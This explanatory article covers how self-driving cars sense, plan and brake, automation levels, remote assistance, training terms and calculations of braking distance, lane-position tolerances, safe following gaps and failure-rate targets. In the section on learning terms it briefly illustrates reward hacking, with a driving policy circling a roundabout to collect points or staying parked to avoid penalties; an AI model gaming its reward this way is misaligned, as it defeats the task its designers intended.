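# Self-driving cars: how precise they must be, and why they cannot learn by experimenting on the road

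## How a self-driving car senses, decides and acts

A self-driving car uses software to do all of the driving, with no human watching the road, at least within stated conditions. Those conditions may be narrow, such as one district in dry weather, or broad, such as several cities by day and night. The best-known examples are driverless taxis. Waymo, a sister company of Google, operates them in more than ten American cities. In August 2026 it opened its newest vehicle, a van called Ojai, to every rider in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, as Washenko (2026) reported in *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*.

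SAE International, an engineering association, sets out the field's standard vocabulary in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It divides driving into these tasks: steering, speeding up and slowing down, detecting and classifying whatever is around the car, responding to it, planning manoeuvres, and making the car noticeable with lights or horn. The list excludes choosing a destination and a departure time.

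Human drivers sense, decide and act more or less at once. A self-driving car's software does this in a loop that repeats many times a second, starting each time with raw measurements and ending with a command to the steering or the brakes. Because the car is heavy, fast and close to people, a small mistake anywhere in the loop can kill someone. This raises the questions of how accurate the loop has to be and how the software can improve when trying unfamiliar manoeuvres in traffic would endanger people.

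Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, just under 14 metres a second, along a street with vehicles parked on the right. A pedestrian steps out from behind a van 25 metres ahead.

### What each sensor measures

A camera records how much light of each colour falls on each point of its chip. Software can use this to recognise a person, read a sign or tell a red light from a green one, but it has to infer distance. A 1.8-metre adult 30 metres away looks as tall in the image as a 1.2-metre child 20 metres away. To estimate how far away a pedestrian is, the software can use the typical size of people, where the feet meet the road, or how the picture shifts as the car moves. Cameras also depend on the available light. Low sun, oncoming headlights, an unlit street or a drop of muddy water on the lens can hide a person.

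A typical lidar unit fires short laser pulses and times their echoes. Light takes about 167 nanoseconds to travel 25 metres and back. Moving the target by one centimetre changes that time by only 67 trillionths of a second, so the timing electronics must be very precise. Thousands of measurements in different directions make up a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture built from dots. Lidar measures distance directly, and it works at night because it supplies its own light. But a point cloud has no colour, so lidar cannot show whether a traffic light is red. Rain, snow and the spray behind a lorry also return echoes, and very reflective road signs can distort the points around them. Waymo (2026) claims that its latest lidar reduces the problems with spray and signs, but gives no measurements of the improvement.

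Radar uses radio waves, which pass through rain, fog and snow much better than light does. It is particularly good at measuring speed, because the wave returning from a target that is moving towards the radar has a slightly higher frequency. One measurement therefore gives a velocity, whereas a camera or a pulsed lidar must compare at least two readings. Waymo (2020) gave this as the main reason for carrying radar alongside its other sensors.

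However, the frequency shift captures only motion along the line between radar and target. The pedestrian at the van, 25 metres ahead and 2 metres to the side, is walking across the road at 1.5 metres a second but approaches along that line at only about 0.12 metres a second. Her frequency shift is therefore nearly the same as a lamp post's. The radar can still track her sideways movement by comparing her position from one reading to the next, but radar has traditionally been weak at measuring position because its picture is coarser than a lidar's. Waymo's current "imaging radar" produces a denser map of distance, speed and size, and is meant to narrow that gap.

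None of the three sensor types can reliably detect a person through a van. Until the pedestrian steps out from behind it, there may be little to measure beyond her feet under the chassis or the top of her head over the roof. Better sensors shorten the time between her becoming visible and the software having a usable measurement of her, but they help very little before she is visible.

Waymo's sixth-generation system, now used in the Ojai, has 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars and a number of external microphones, with overlapping views all around the vehicle to a distance of up to 500 metres (Waymo, 2024). The microphones pick up sirens and railway crossings, sometimes before an emergency vehicle comes into view. The main camera chip has 17 megapixels, and Waymo says sharper cameras let it use fewer of them. Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation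 Driver* compares the new system with the older Jaguar taxis, which carry 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars. Excluding microphones, the number of sensors has fallen from 40 to 23.

The counts in circulation do not quite agree. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo launches services with cheaper robotaxis in Los Angeles* (2026) gives the Ojai five lidars. Five is the older car's number, so the newspaper may have carried it over, or the production van may differ from what Waymo announced in 2024. Nothing much hangs on it. The purpose of the overlap is the same either way: short-range lidars cover the same ground as the cameras, so that the software can attach a measured distance to a patch of image, and when dirt or glare blinds a camera there are still lidar and radar readings of that part of the street. (Tesla relies on cameras without lidar, and engineers dispute whether that is enough.)

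All this produces a great deal of data. Take an ordinary 8-megapixel camera that stores 12 bits for each pixel and takes 30 pictures a second:

- 8 million pixels × 12 bits = 96 million bits, or 12 megabytes per picture
- 12 megabytes × 30 pictures = 360 megabytes per second
- ten such cameras = 3.6 gigabytes per second, or about 13 terabytes in an hour

That figure is for uncompressed camera data and doesn't include lidar or radar. Thirteen 17-megapixel cameras would produce almost 10 gigabytes a second at the same bit depth and frame rate, which are assumed here because Waymo publishes neither.

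*A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, a third party's notes on a 2025 conference talk by Tesla's head of AI, describes a neural network that takes in video from seven 5-megapixel cameras at 36 frames a second and keeps the last 30 seconds as context. Divided into patches of 5 by 5 pixels, that video makes about 1.5 billion patches. With maps, motion readings and sound included, the speaker rounded the total up to 2 billion tokens, the units of data that a neural network processes. The network outputs two tokens, the next steering command and the next acceleration command. Almost all of the input (sky, shopfronts, the texture of the asphalt) is irrelevant to those commands, and the software has a fraction of a second to find the part that matters.

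### From measurements to a scene

Perception is the software that turns raw sensor data into a description of the objects, lanes and signals around the car. Much of its work is sensor fusion, which combines camera, lidar and radar readings into one estimate.

The simplest version of fusion is a weighted average. Suppose that the camera software puts the pedestrian at 27 metres with a typical error of 2 metres, and the radar puts her at 25.3 metres with a typical error of 0.3 metres. If the two errors have nothing to do with each other, the best combined estimate weights each reading by one over its squared error:

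*d* = (27/2² + 25.3/0.3²) ÷ (1/2² + 1/0.3²) ≈ 25.34 metres

The combined distance estimate depends mostly on the radar, and its typical error, just under 0.3 metres, is only slightly smaller than the radar's own. The camera adds almost nothing to the distance estimate, but it identifies the object as a person. The formula assumes that the sensors' errors are independent. A downpour that degrades the camera and the lidar together breaks this assumption, making the combined estimate appear more certain than it should.

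The software must also correct for any time gap between the lidar measurement and the camera image before it can match them. If the lidar measured the pedestrian 50 milliseconds before the camera took its picture, the car has moved about 0.7 metres in between.

Current systems mostly learn how to combine the readings instead of applying a formula an engineer wrote. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a "sensor fusion encoder", a neural network that takes in camera, lidar and radar data over time. It outputs a list of objects with their properties, along with embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that store information with no convenient name. The pedestrian appears in the object list as a box with a position, a size and a speed. The fact that her head is turned towards her phone might be stored only in the embeddings.

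The car must also work out its own position, which is called localisation. In a street with tall buildings, satellite navigation can be off by several metres, which is more than the width of a lane. Waymo's cars therefore compare their sensor data with a detailed map made beforehand and find the position where the two match, as Automotive Dive explained when the sixth-generation system came out. The car hardly needs a map to brake for a person straight ahead, because its sensors measure the person's position relative to the car. The map helps it interpret the surroundings, such as whether there is a crossing behind a van, where the lane ends and which traffic light applies to its lane.

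A map can also stand in for things temporarily missing from the road. SAE International gives the example of a motorway driving system that needs visible lane lines. Where the lines have worn off, it can continue briefly using the map, its other sensors and the path of the vehicle in front.

### Choosing a path and braking

The scene will have changed by the time the brakes take effect, so the software has to predict what happens next. The pedestrian may keep walking, notice the car and stop, or step back behind the van. The software assigns a probability to each of these, and does the same for the cyclist behind and the oncoming car. The predictions also depend on what the self-driving car does, since a pedestrian who notices it slowing down is more likely to keep crossing.

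The next layer, the planner, decides the path and speed the car will follow. A common design generates many candidate paths, scores each against the predicted futures and takes the one with the lowest expected penalty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collision carries a penalty of 1,000 points and hard braking carries 5, for the discomfort and the risk from behind, and that braking would stop the car in time. If the chance that the pedestrian walks into the car's path is 70 per cent, keeping the present speed has an expected penalty of 700, so the planner brakes. The two penalties are equal when the chance is half a per cent, and below that the planner keeps the car at its present speed.

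This is why errors in perception and prediction matter. If the software rates a real pedestrian as a 0.3 per cent risk, the planner in this example drives at her, and if it rates a drifting plastic bag as a 2 per cent risk, the car brakes hard unnecessarily with a lorry behind it. Moving the threshold makes one kind of mistake less common and the other more common, without eliminating either.

The same arithmetic applies before the pedestrian appears. A planner can allow for the possibility that somebody might come out from the hidden space behind the van, and pass it more slowly or further out. Careful human drivers do this without much thought, but software does it only if somebody builds it in or the training data contain examples of it.

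In Waymo's system, one network component, the "world decoder", both predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own path. Separate onboard software checks that path before the car follows it. Waymo does not publish the list of checks, but one might be whether the path passes through the box around the pedestrian. Such a check is possible only because the system keeps an explicit object list alongside its embeddings. A slower vision-language model (a network that processes images and text together), derived from Google's Gemini, runs in parallel to handle situations where geometry is a poor guide. Waymo's example is a burning vehicle beside a physically clear lane, where the car should turn round or take another street even though it could drive past without hitting anything.

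Waymo first trains a large "teacher" version of each of these networks, which is too big to run in a car. It then trains a smaller "student" to reproduce the teacher's output, and the car runs the student. Outsiders cannot judge from Waymo's account how much skill is lost in this step.

The last step, control, turns the chosen path into a steering angle and a brake pressure. The planner sets a target deceleration, the controller applies the brake pressure that should produce it, wheel and motion sensors measure the actual slowing, and the controller corrects the difference. Without this feedback, the car would travel further than planned on wet leaves, where the same pressure slows it less than on dry asphalt. Meanwhile, the cameras take 30 pictures a second, so at 50 km/h the car covers 46 centimetres between pictures. With each new set of readings, the software revises its estimate of where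 the pedestrian is and whether she has stopped.

### Separate modules or one network

For most of the field's history, engineers built the steps above as separate modules, each passing a defined output to the next. This lets them trace a fault to the module that caused it. Suppose a car fails to brake for a pedestrian. If she is missing from the object list, the fault is in perception, but if she is on the list and the planned path did not stop for her, the fault is in planning. A team can also test and repair one module without changing the others.

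The weak point is the hand-over to the planner, which receives only what the object list has fields for. The phone in a pedestrian's hand is lost unless somebody thought to include it beforehand. Hand-written planning rules also multiply, because there are thousands of variants of trade-offs such as how much room to leave beside a van whose door might open against how far to cross the centre line.

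An end-to-end model is a single trained network that turns sensor data into a driving path without separately built modules. During training, the error in the final path feeds back through the whole network, so the part that processes images learns to keep the features that matter for driving. Engineers don't have to specify these features in advance, but it is hard to tell afterwards which ones the network has learned to use.

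Tesla is the most prominent developer to have switched to this design. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, the company had scrapped its older code a couple of years earlier. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, told a conference that modules had been much easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult". Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports that he made the same case in a post after the talk, contrasting Tesla with companies that separate perception, planning and control. If third-party notes on his talk are right, he also acknowledged the main challenges, which were the enormous input, the difficulty of interpreting the network and giving safety guarantees, and evaluation.

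Wayve, a British company that supplies driving software to carmakers such as Nissan, likewise trains a single model for the whole task, which it argues adapts more easily to new cities. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, also said in *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, an interview hosted by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, that for a company with many different customers, one general model is cheaper to maintain than a separate network for each application.

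Waymo places its system between the two designs. Its networks pass embeddings to one another, and training signals run through the whole chain, as they would in an end-to-end model. The system also represents objects and road layout explicitly, for use by the checking layer and in simulation. Tsui's slide deck *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows the same arrangement, with camera, lidar and radar data going in and driving actions and predictions about other road users coming out. In research, Waymo has also tried a purer end-to-end model called EMMA, which Vanhoucke presented in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*. EMMA takes images, a route command such as "turn left" and the car's recent motion written as text, and returns the points the car should drive through next.

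In August 2026 Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). He said that even the largest AI models still hallucinate, meaning that they produce confident output with no basis in the input. He has an obvious interest in saying so, as do Tesla and Wayve in saying the opposite. These companies have published descriptions of their designs and arguments for them, but no test in which the two kinds of system drove the same roads under the same conditions. The two designs also differ less in practice now that Waymo trains its chain as a whole. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether an explicit object list and an independent check on the final path are worth the engineering effort.

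### Automation levels and their limits

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, according to which tasks the system performs and which are left to a person.

| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching the road | If the system cannot go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Human | Human | Human |
| 1 | Driver assistance | System does one, human the other | Human | Human |
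| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Human | Human |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Human, when the system requests it |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System, without limits on where or when | System | System |

The important change comes between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 the car may steer and brake for long periods, but the person in the seat is still legally and practically the driver and must spot a pedestrian the software misses. At Level 3 nobody has to watch the road, but someone must be ready to take over within seconds of an alert. Level 4 cars, which include driverless taxis, need no such person.

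A level describes the role that the designers gave the system, not how well it performs, though people often misread it as a quality rating. It applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can offer several levels. Automatic emergency braking does not count towards a level, because it intervenes only for a moment and never takes over the driving. Brand names add to the confusion. The product Tesla sells as "Full Self-Driving" requires constant human supervision, so it is Level 2. SAE International lists both "self-driving" and "autonomous" as deprecated terms.

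Level 4 and Level 5 differ in their operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours in which a system is meant to drive itself. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. A company can change the domain when problems arise. In May 2026 Waymo suspended its service on American freeways over concerns about flooded roads and construction zones, but continued on city streets, as the Los Angeles Times reported. Weather can also change during a trip, so a car that starts inside its domain may be taken outside it by a snowstorm. The system then has to determine whether the change is serious enough to stop.

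When a self-driving car cannot continue safely, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. A Level 4 car with a failing computer might switch to a backup, turn on its hazard lights and pull over to the shoulder. Where there is no shoulder, it may stop in its lane, which can be dangerous on a fast road, so "minimal" means the least risk available under the circumstances. By contrast, SAE International counts urgent responses to traffic, such as braking for the pedestrian, as normal operation, and the car drives on once she has crossed.

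Before a company lets its cars drive without a human driver, it usually tests the software with a safety driver, a trained person in the car who takes over when the software makes a mistake. Miles driven on public roads with no human driver in the car are called rider-only miles. According to Tsui, Waymo had driven more than 170 million of them by the end of 2025.

### Remote assistance

A car with nobody at the wheel will sometimes get stuck. SAE International describes one that stops because an object in its lane appears too large to drive over. A person in an office looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. This is called remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere provides information or advice but the car still does all of the driving. In remote driving, the distant person steers and brakes in real time, and SAE International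 does not regard that as automation.

Waymo says its staff only assist. According to Waymo (2024), they can propose a path, which the car's software evaluates and may reject, and the car may stop and stay put if that is the safest option. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 people are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. They respond to requests and do not continuously watch any car. The median one-way delay on the connection is 150 milliseconds to centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds to those abroad.

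Those numbers show that a remote helper could not have saved the pedestrian. At 150 milliseconds each way, the car travels more than 4 metres while the picture goes out and the answer comes back, even before counting the time a person needs to understand the scene and react. The car therefore has to handle emergencies itself. Remote staff can help with puzzling situations in which the car can safely stop and wait.

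Companies differ in how much control they give remote staff. In 2026 the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven companies and published the results in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Tesla replied that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. Reuters reported in *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) that Waymo told the senator some of its American staff could prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles an hour to clear a lane, but had not done so outside training. Average one-way connection delays across the industry ranged from about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility, a shuttle operator, gave a worst case of 500. Several companies said that their cars seek a minimal risk condition if the connection fails.

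All seven companies refused to say how often their cars need help, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how much of the driving skill is in the software. The companies also said their cars would disregard bad advice. But the senator's office cites a case in which a remote worker gave a Waymo car wrong information and the car then passed a school bus with its stop sign out. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, looked into the case. Markey is a critic of the industry, and his staff wrote the report to argue for regulation, but one confirmed case is enough to show that the software does not reject all bad advice.

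### How the software learns: the basic terms

Much of what the planner does today comes from training, and the research on training has its own vocabulary.

A *policy* is the rule, programmed or learned, that maps what the system observes to what it does. It can be as small as "if a person is in the lane ahead, brake" or as large as a network that turns camera images into steering commands. *Imitation learning* trains the policy to copy recorded human driving. *Reinforcement learning* trains it by trial and error to maximise a numerical *reward*, such as one point for every metre of progress and minus 1,000 for a collision.

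Trial and error requires *exploration*, taking an action that does not look best now in order to learn what it does. A policy that has always braked for pedestrians has produced no data on whether a gentle swerve would have worked better. The only way to get that data is to swerve at some point, which harms no one in a simulator.

*Distributional shift* is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it encounters in use. A network trained on the streets of Phoenix may do badly in snow, where lane markings are hidden and people wear bulky coats and walk in the road. The policy's own errors can also cause a shift. If the car drifts slightly off the line a human would take, it ends up in positions that appear in none of the human recordings.

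*Reward hacking* means earning the reward in a way its designer did not intend. If a policy earns one point per metre driven, it could collect points indefinitely by circling a roundabout and never deliver a passenger. If the designer adds a large penalty for collisions, the policy can learn to stay parked instead.

Waymo says its driving software learns by trial and error in simulation rather than on the street, receiving rewards and penalties for its actions. Separately, an automated "critic" searches the real fleet's records for poor driving. Waymo then generates better alternatives to what the car did, adds them to the training data, tests the new version in the simulator and releases it only after a safety review. But the company also says that no amount of simulation can replace real driverless trips, because simulation and test drives do not reproduce the full range of situations and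 reactions that a car meets on its own. If the company is right, the software has to learn a good deal from events on public roads that nobody was free to set up as an experiment.

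## Calculations of how precise the car must be

Some requirements for a self-driving car follow from the laws of motion and the width of the road. A car's stopping distance and its spare room in a lane can be calculated on paper, and the answers apply whether the software consists of separate modules or one network. But they depend on assumptions, such as how hard the car in front might brake, and much of the disagreement about precision is about those assumptions.

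### Delay and braking distance

The distance a car covers during a delay is its speed multiplied by the delay. At 30 metres a second (108 km/h), a car travels 3 metres during a 100-millisecond delay.

Braking adds to that. A car that loses *a* metres per second of speed every second stops after *v*/*a* seconds. Its average speed during that time is *v*/2, so:

braking distance = (*v*/*a*) × (*v*/2) = *v*²/(2*a*)

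*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car travelling at 30 m/s that brakes at 10 m/s² and stops in 45 metres. A deceleration of 10 m/s² is very hard braking even on dry asphalt. At 5 m/s², a fair assumption for a wet road, the stopping distance doubles to 90 metres.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead and the car brakes at 7 m/s². At 50 km/h, braking takes 13.8 metres. That leaves 11.2 metres, or 0.81 seconds, for everything that has to happen first, from the sensor reading to the build-up of brake pressure. At 60 km/h, braking takes 19.8 metres and only 0.31 seconds remain. At 40 km/h, the car has 1.46 seconds. Slowing from 50 to 40 km/h beside a row of parked vans therefore gains 0.65 seconds, which is more than a faster computer could save if the old one needed only a few tenths of a second.

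Small delays matter because a car loses most of its speed near the end of its braking distance. If a car travelling at 50 km/h would have stopped exactly at a pedestrian's feet, a further delay of 100 milliseconds means that it starts braking 1.4 metres closer to her and hits her at about 16 km/h.

Software can react faster than people. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) reports a typical reaction time of 600 to 700 milliseconds for human drivers and a measured delay of 277 milliseconds for one team's driverless racing software. With these delays, a human driver would stop about 1.5 metres from the pedestrian, and the racing software would stop more than 7 metres from her.

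Computing is only part of the delay. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) breaks down the 500 milliseconds between an event and the response in a remotely driven car. The camera accounted for about 120 milliseconds and moving the steering for about 270, calculated by subtracting the other parts from the measured total. A car with no remote driver avoids the network delay but still needs a camera and moving parts, so it may still take longer than a tenth of a second to respond even if its planner decides ten times a second.

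Delay also makes steering unstable, an effect the braking formula leaves out. A controller working from an old position corrects an error that has since changed, overshoots, and corrects the overshoot just as late. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that cars in a simulator completed at least 91 per cent of their routes with up to 100 milliseconds of added delay, but at most 8 per cent with 200 milliseconds.

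*SWIFT* (2026) reports a more gradual decline for a different network on 220 simulated routes. The network's driving score was 76 with a delay of 100 milliseconds, 50 with 500 and 11 with 1,000. It also made fewer decisions per second at the longer delays, so the scores reflect both effects. A delay of 100 milliseconds was tolerable in both tests, but performance collapsed at very different delays, and neither figure is a general limit for cars.

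### Position within the lane

The width of the lane limits how far off a car's estimate of its own position can be. *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (Reid, Houts and colleagues, 2019), written at Ford, derives the limits for American roads. An American freeway lane is 3.6 metres wide, and the widest car in the standard passenger class is 2.1 metres wide. Such a car, driving in the middle of the lane, has 0.75 metres of room for error on each side.

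Bends use up some of this, because a straight-sided car takes up more width in a curved lane. Reid and colleagues draw a rectangular box around the car, large enough to contain its possible position errors, and ask how wide that box can be before a corner leaves the lane:

*x* = √((*r* + *w*/2)² − (*y*/2)²) + *w*/2 − *r*

Here *x* is the width of the box, *y* its length, *w* the width of the lane and *r* the radius of the bend. The longest car in the class is 5.8 metres, so with 1.5 metres of possible error at each end the box is 8.8 metres long. On a tight freeway interchange with a radius of 150 metres, the widest box that fits is 3.54 metres. Subtracting the car's 2.1-metre width and halving the rest leaves 0.72 metres on each side.

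An error in heading also uses up part of the 0.72 metres. If the car points slightly further left than its software calculates, its front corner is further left too. As a rule of thumb, the sideways error plus the car's length times the heading error (in radians) must stay below 0.72 metres. For a 5.8-metre car, a heading error of 1.5 degrees uses up 0.15 metres, leaving 0.57 metres for sideways error.

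On local streets the lanes are narrower and the bends tighter. In a 3-metre lane with a radius of 20 metres, the same steps reduce the budget from 0.45 metres to 0.33, and then to 0.29 after a heading error of half a degree. These are the resulting limits for the largest passenger cars:

| Road | Requirement | Sideways | Along the road | Heading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Hard limit | 0.57 m | 1.40 m | 1.5° |
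| Freeway | 95% of the time | 0.20 m | 0.48 m | 0.51° |
| Local street | Hard limit | 0.29 m | 0.29 m | 0.5° |
| Local street | 95% of the time | 0.10 m | 0.10 m | 0.17° |

The limit on error along the freeway is partly a design choice. Reid and colleagues started with 1.5 metres, less than half the length of a small car, so that the car could find its exit. On local streets, when a car turns a right-angled corner, an error along the first street becomes a sideways error on the next, so both directions have the same limit.

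The car may exceed the hard limits only about once in 100 million hours. This is hard to check, so the table also gives the accuracy the car should achieve 95 per cent of the time. The conversion assumes that errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, in which the once-in-100-million error is 2.92 times as large as the 95 per cent error. Real position errors may not follow this distribution. For example, a system that is normally accurate to within 5 centimetres, but is wrong by a metre once a month because it matches the wrong kerb to its map, easily passes the 95 per cent test but breaks the hard limit.

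The car's measured position also goes out of date between updates. At 130 km/h, a car that updates its position ten times a second travels 3.6 metres between updates. Reid and colleagues want this distance to be about a tenth of the allowed position error along the road, which takes 200 updates a second on a freeway. Lidar and satellite navigation provide only 10 to 20, so the car uses motion sensors to track its position between them.

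The limits apply to the car's position relative to the map, and the map can be wrong too. *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) divides the allowed error equally between positioning and the map, and arrives at a sideways limit of 0.41 metres for keeping to a freeway lane. That is close to 0.57 divided by √2, the expected result for two independent errors of equal size. The limit for knowing which lane the car is in is looser, at 1.11 metres.

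*Operational requirements for localization in autonomous vehicles* (2023) argues that limits based only on road geometry are far too restrictive in practice. A car in the outermost lane can safely drift a little towards an empty shoulder, and drifting into the next lane matters less when there is a gap in it. This is a good objection to applying one number everywhere. But the geometric limits are generous in another respect, since they allot all the spare width to localisation error and leave none for control error, such as a controller holding the car 20 centimetres off its intended line. Reid and colleagues also left out, as exceptions, some residential lanes that are only 2.7 metres wide. In these lanes the widest car has 0.30 metres to spare on each side, before allowing for bends or heading error.

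### Measuring the position of other vehicles

How precisely the car must locate other vehicles depends on what it will do with the measurement. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car travelling at 30 m/s with a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead. If the vehicle is in the car's lane and there is no room to change lanes, the car must immediately start braking at 3 m/s² or more (30² divided by 2 × 150). If the vehicle is on the side of the road, the car does not need to brake hard.

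A 5-metre sideways error in position can turn one situation into the other, even though it is only 3.3 per cent of the distance. An error of 5 or even 15 metres along the road would hardly change the braking. The paper therefore proposes measuring sideways position in fractions of a lane width and judging errors along the road as a percentage of the distance. An average error in metres over all objects and directions can hide the mistakes that change the car's decision.

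### The safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, describe a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in their paper. The model turns common-sense rules of driving, such as not hitting anyone from behind, into formulas that software can check. The best-known formula gives the smallest safe gap to the car in front.

The formula covers a specific bad case. The car in front brakes as hard as the model allows. The car behind keeps speeding up for the whole of its response time, and then brakes only as hard as it has promised to. The gap is safe if both cars come to a stop without touching. Let *v* be the speed of the car behind and *u* the speed of the car in front, *t* the response time, *k* the acceleration during it, *b* the braking of the car behind and *B* the braking of the car in front:

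safe distance = *vt* + ½*kt*² + (*v* + *kt*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*)

Suppose that both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², own braking of 4 m/s² and braking of 8 m/s² by the car in front. The terms are:

- *vt*, the distance covered at the present speed during the response time: 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres
- ½*kt*², the extra distance from speeding up: ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 0.25 metres
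- (*v* + *kt*)²/(2*b*), the braking distance from the 21 m/s that the car has then reached: 21² ÷ 8 = 55.1 metres
- *u*²/(2*B*), the braking distance of the car in front, which the formula subtracts: 20² ÷ 16 = 25 metres

The result is 40.4 metres, or about two seconds of travel. Where the formula gives a negative number, the safe distance is zero.

Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter most:

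| Change | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Response time 0.1 s | 28.0 m |
| Response time 1 s | 56.5 m |
| Own braking 8 m/s² | 12.8 m |
| Car in front stops instantly | 65.4 m |
| Slippery road, both cars brake half as hard | 70.5 m |

The assumption about how hard the car itself will brake affects the following distance more than cutting the response time from half a second to a tenth. The designer also has some control over it, because a car designed to brake harder can follow more closely, but harder braking is less comfortable and increases the risk of being hit from behind.

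No one controls how hard the car in front brakes, and the car behind cannot measure it in advance. If the car in front brakes harder than the model allows, the guarantee no longer holds. Setting the assumed maximum braking very high would cover nearly every vehicle, but would treat each one as though it could stop instantly. With 5-metre cars travelling at 20 m/s, a lane carries about 1,600 cars an hour at a gap of 40.4 metres and about 1,000 at a gap of 65.4 metres. The paper therefore proposes that regulators choose the values, since the choice trades safety against traffic flow.

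The formula also assumes that the software has measured every distance and speed correctly and detected every car. If the software overestimates the speed of the car in front by 1 m/s, it subtracts 27.6 metres instead of 25, and the gap it accepts is 2.6 metres too short. If it fails to detect that car, it does not calculate a gap at all.

The model also makes assumptions about how other people drive. The car in front must not reverse, and it should keep a safe distance from whatever it is following. If it swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary vehicle, a car behind it travelling at 30 m/s with excellent brakes would need to be 45 metres back to stop in time. Many motorway drivers follow more closely than that, and the model permits it, so a car can crash even though it obeyed every rule. The model makes a similar assumption about people hidden behind parked vehicles. The car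 must be careful where it cannot see, but it may assume that nobody will dart out faster than a preset limit. If a pedestrian exceeds that limit and the car cannot stop, the car is not responsible under the model.

The stated goal is a car that never causes an accident, because no car can avoid every accident. A proof shows that there would be no collisions if every road user followed the rules. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checks part of the mathematics with a theorem prover called KeYmaera X, proving that the rule for following another car prevents collisions along the direction of travel. This rules out a mistake in that part of the reasoning, but does not measure how often real drivers break the assumptions.

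### Failures per decision, per hour and per mile

Reid and colleagues report that there were 1.18 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads in 2016. Driving 100 million miles at an average of 30 miles an hour takes 3.3 million hours, or 12 billion seconds. The Mobileye system makes a decision every 100 milliseconds, so it would make about 1.2 × 10¹¹ decisions over that distance. With human drivers, there is therefore roughly one death for every hundred billion 100-millisecond intervals of driving.

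The software can be allowed more than one mistake in a hundred billion decisions, because most mistakes are harmless. If the software overlooks a slower car 100 metres ahead and detects it a tenth of a second later, passengers will not notice. According to *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020), if a sensor identifies an object in 59 frames out of 60, the miss should not count as a failure if it has no effect on safe driving.

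The other reason is that errors come in clusters. A detector that processes ten frames a second and misses one in 60 misses ten frames a minute. If the misses are scattered, each one delays detection by a tenth of a second. At the same error rate, low sun shining into the lens could make all ten come in a row. The car would then go a full second without detecting anything and cover 14 metres at 50 km/h, more than the 11.2 metres it had to spare for the pedestrian. If errors were independent, the probability of ten misses in a row starting at any given frame would be about 2 in 10¹⁸, but the same glare can affect many consecutive frames.

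Engineers therefore set targets for dangerous failures per hour or per mile. Reid and colleagues start from the safety of American commercial aviation, which they put at about 100 times that of road travel per vehicle mile. They work backwards as follows:

- The target is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatal crashes per mile, or one in 5 billion miles.
- They assume that one failure in 100 leads to a fatal crash, so the whole car may have 2 × 10⁻⁸ failures per mile.
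- Half of that goes to the vehicle's mechanical and electrical parts and half to the self-driving system, which gives each 10⁻⁸.
- Localisation gets a tenth of the self-driving system's share, 10⁻⁹ per mile, or about 10⁻⁸ per hour.

The one-in-100 ratio comes from police reports, which miss many minor crashes, and is claimed to be right only to within a factor of ten. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye use a simpler method. They assume that human driving causes one death per million hours, about three times the 2016 rate at 30 miles an hour, and ask for a thousandfold improvement, to 10⁻⁹ per hour. At the same speed, the aviation-based target is 6 × 10⁻⁹ fatal crashes per hour, about six times looser than Mobileye's. Both targets are based on judgments about how much safer than people a machine should be before the public accepts it, not on physics.

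### Redundant sensors and shared causes

No single sensor comes near such rates, so designers combine several. Suppose that a camera system and a radar system each miss a dangerous object once in 10,000 encounters. If the misses are independent, the chance that both miss the same object is:

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

Together, the two mediocre sensors are 10,000 times more reliable than either one alone.

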